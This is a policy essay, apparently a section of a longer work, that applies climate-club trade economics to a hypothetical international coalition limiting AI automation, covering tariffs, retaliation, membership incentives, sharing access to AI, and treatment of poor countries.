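Small tariffs work well when the club requires only a low carbon price. At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions. The club then has few members, so outsiders face the tariff in few markets and it hurts them even less.

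This is because a higher carbon price makes joining more expensive without increasing the penalty for staying out. A large country might charge $2.50 a tonne out of self-interest alone when the worldwide damage from a tonne is $25, and $10 when the damage is $100. Joining would mean raising its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. As AI improved, countries would give up more by restraining it, so an AI coalition would face the same problem.

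Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and this assumption matters a great deal. For example, with a $25 carbon price, no tariff and all other rich countries in the club, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Of this $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the club's tariff and $36.7 billion from charging the tariff to the remaining outsiders. Without that second gain, the advantage of joining would fall to $7.4 billion, which retaliation by the outsiders could wipe out.

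Nordhaus would change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries most likely to face the tariffs would have to agree. Barrett and Dannenberg find a promise not to retaliate unconvincing, because the expectation of retaliation is what keeps countries from raising tariffs. In their model, allowing retaliation makes it more likely that staying out is every country's best choice, whatever the others do.

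### A model with retaliation

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models a climate club in which outsiders can retaliate with trade taxes of their own. The model covers 18 industries and uses trade and emissions data from 2014. A group of founders first sets the highest carbon price that every country would accept rather than face the club's tariffs. The other countries then decide whether to join.

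If the EU and the United States founded the club, that price would be $53 a tonne and world emissions would fall by 18.6%. If China were also a founder, the price would be $89 and emissions would fall by 28.0%. The larger club would achieve 68% of the cut that would be best for the world, compared with about 45% for the EU and the United States and 33% for the EU alone.

In all three cases, the founders choose a price low enough that every country joins. A stronger group of founders therefore gets a stricter agreement, not more members. Bourany (2024) also finds that a club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax. For AI, a weak coalition might still get wide membership if it restricted only a few decisions, such as dismissals and loan refusals.

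Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also tested carbon border taxes without a club. These cut emissions by only 1.3%, partly because they don't apply to anything that countries make and use at home. A border charge on AI would likewise miss automated hospitals and ministries.

Their result is more reassuring than Nordhaus's, but outsiders in the model can only use trade taxes. They cannot withhold magnets, threaten ministers with visa bans or single out one member's aircraft industry, as governments have done. The model also takes the founders' commitment for granted. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) explains why governments facing elections may avoid firm commitments. If the penalties are strong enough to make any government comply, the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one party over another. With weaker penalties, compliance depends on who wins, and the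 party in power can campaign on that difference.

The simple theory can also fail when countries differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their fuel needs and in the damage they suffer from climate change. Depending on how far the groups differ, an embargo on outsiders can secure the agreement, make no difference or backfire.

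### When would a state join?

If a government cares only about national income, it will join an AI agreement when the trade penalty for staying out costs more than it would gain from unrestricted AI automation. This gain is net of any harm to its own people that the government takes into account. A government worried about falling behind militarily would also count avoiding that as part of the gain.

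Suppose a country produces 1,000 a year and sells 150 of that to the coalition. When the coalition restricts those imports, the country finds other buyers for most of the goods, but at lower prices. It loses a tenth of the value of its sales to the coalition, or 15.

If unrestricted automation would raise its income by 10, the country is 5 better off joining. If better AI increased that gain to 50, the country would be 35 better off staying out. To make joining worthwhile again, the coalition would have to impose a loss of a third of the value of the country's sales instead of a tenth.

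The penalty may grow too, because an automated country has more to sell. If 20 of the 50 came from extra exports to the coalition, a complete ban would remove that 20 as well, cutting the advantage of staying out from 35 to 15. The threat is therefore more effective against a country that automates its export factories than against one that automates its shops, hospitals and offices.

A large home market also weakens the penalty. If a country with the same output sold only 50 to the coalition, it would lose 5 instead of 15. Trade among non-parties weakens the penalty too. If other non-parties bought the goods at close to the old price, the loss on sales of 150 might fall to 5% of their value, or 7.5. Those non-parties would also get the goods at a discount, as China and India did with Russian oil, which would give them a reason to stay out.

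### Three possible coalitions

The table applies the same calculation to real countries, using approximate figures for goods trade in 2024. It shows what each country would lose, per 1,000 of national income, if it lost a tenth of the value of its sales to the coalition. The shares of world imports count the EU as a single buyer.

| Coalition | Share of world goods imports | Mexico's loss | Brazil's loss | China's loss | United States' loss |
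|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 27% | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| The same with the United States | 44% | 30 | 5 | 8 | Member |
| The same with the United States and China | 57% | 30 | 9 | Member | Member |

The actual losses could be larger or smaller. As more large markets close, a country has fewer places to send its goods, so Brazil might lose well over a tenth of the value of its sales to the largest coalition. China has sold less to the United States since 2024, which would reduce its loss. Nordhaus's model gives a similar figure for China. In the model, each percentage point of American tariff lowers China's national income by 0.018%, so a 50% tariff would lower it by 0.9% if the effect grew in proportion.

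A coalition without the United States or China would be too weak to bring in either of them. A gain from automation of only 1% of national income would outweigh the penalty the coalition could impose. The coalition would also have little computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the capacity of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China. But the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, Japan makes other essential equipment, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Withholding these would put more pressure on the United States and China than an import tariff, but it would also risk the United States cutting off cloud services and finished chips. The coalition could realistically protect its own markets from some leakage and set up an agreement that a larger power might join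 later.

With the United States as a member, the coalition could put heavy pressure on countries that depend on the American market. Mexico would lose about 3% of its income by staying out, so it would probably join unless it expected automation to raise its income by more than that. The coalition would also control most of the world's AI computing. China would remain outside, with its own chips and models and a huge home market. It could supply other non-parties, and the world might settle into two blocs, with the coalition unable to grow. A coalition led by China without the United States would have less power over other countries' exports. China buys about 13% of the world's goods imports, and much of that is oil, metal ores and food that it could not easily refuse.

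If the United States and China both joined, no outsider could offer a market or a supply of AI on the same scale, so most smaller countries would have a strong reason to follow. But trade penalties probably could not force these two to join, because the penalties would need their support to be effective and they could withstand them better than any other country. They would have to want the agreement for their own reasons, for instance because each feared the effects of unrestricted automation at home or in the other's armed forces. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's strongest club also depends on China joining willingly, since China is one of its founders.

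### Sharing the benefits of AI

The coalition can also make joining more attractive by offering benefits to members. In the earlier example, a country that gains 50 from automation and loses 15 from the penalty would join if membership brought it benefits worth more than 35. If 40 countries of that size each needed 35, the founders would have to provide 1,400 a year. That would be 3.5% of the founders' combined output of 40,000, or about ten times the share of income that rich countries give in foreign aid.

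Sharing AI would cost members less than paying cash. They could offer low-cost access to models for permitted uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug design. Serving one more user costs the provider little, and that user may gain a lot. The benefit would also grow as AI improved, whereas a fixed payment, like a fixed tariff, would become a weaker incentive. However, some of AI's economic value comes from automation that the agreement forbids, so permitted uses might not fully make up for what a country would forgo by joining.

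The coalition would do better to offer online access than copies of the models, because it could withdraw access from a country that left. Free open-weight models would reduce the value of the offer.

Economists disagree about combining payments with penalties. Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of the club because arguments over them could break it up. For example, if three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110. A fixed formula, such as access in proportion to population, would leave less to bargain over.

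Barrett finds that payments alone do little to increase cooperation, because the rich countries then need a reason to keep paying. In the Montreal Protocol, though, payments helped make the threat of trade restrictions fair to poorer countries. Combining the two seems a better guide for AI, because a threat without payments would pressure many countries to give up income for a limit that others had designed.

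### Rich clubs and poor countries

Penalties work best against small, export-dependent countries, and many of these countries are poor and do little to drive automation worldwide. Barrett asks who has the right to decide what such a country should do and how severely to punish it if it refuses. If the agreement seems unfair, blunt trade restrictions may only provoke a trade war.

Some countries that stay out are not free-riding. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against countries that benefit from others' efforts without contributing, and that a country with no interest in the goal is not one of them. A country with one doctor for every 10,000 people may use AI to diagnose patients who would otherwise see nobody. This use replaces few workers and takes no business from the coalition, so a penalty would be hard to justify.

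Climate proposals offer several ways to treat poor countries differently. Nordhaus would exempt them until they reached middle income. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) would instead let low-emitting developing countries join with a later net-zero deadline, 2055. They could receive money from the club's funds as members and face lower tariffs if they stayed out. The largest emitters would get neither the later deadline nor the lower tariffs.

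An AI agreement could adopt similar terms, but a general exemption would attract companies that wanted to automate freely and export to the coalition. The agreement could instead exempt services for a country's own people, such as clinics and schools, and apply the limit only to exports. A clinic could then keep its AI system, but a foreign carmaker that opened an automated factory in the same country would still face the limit on its exports.
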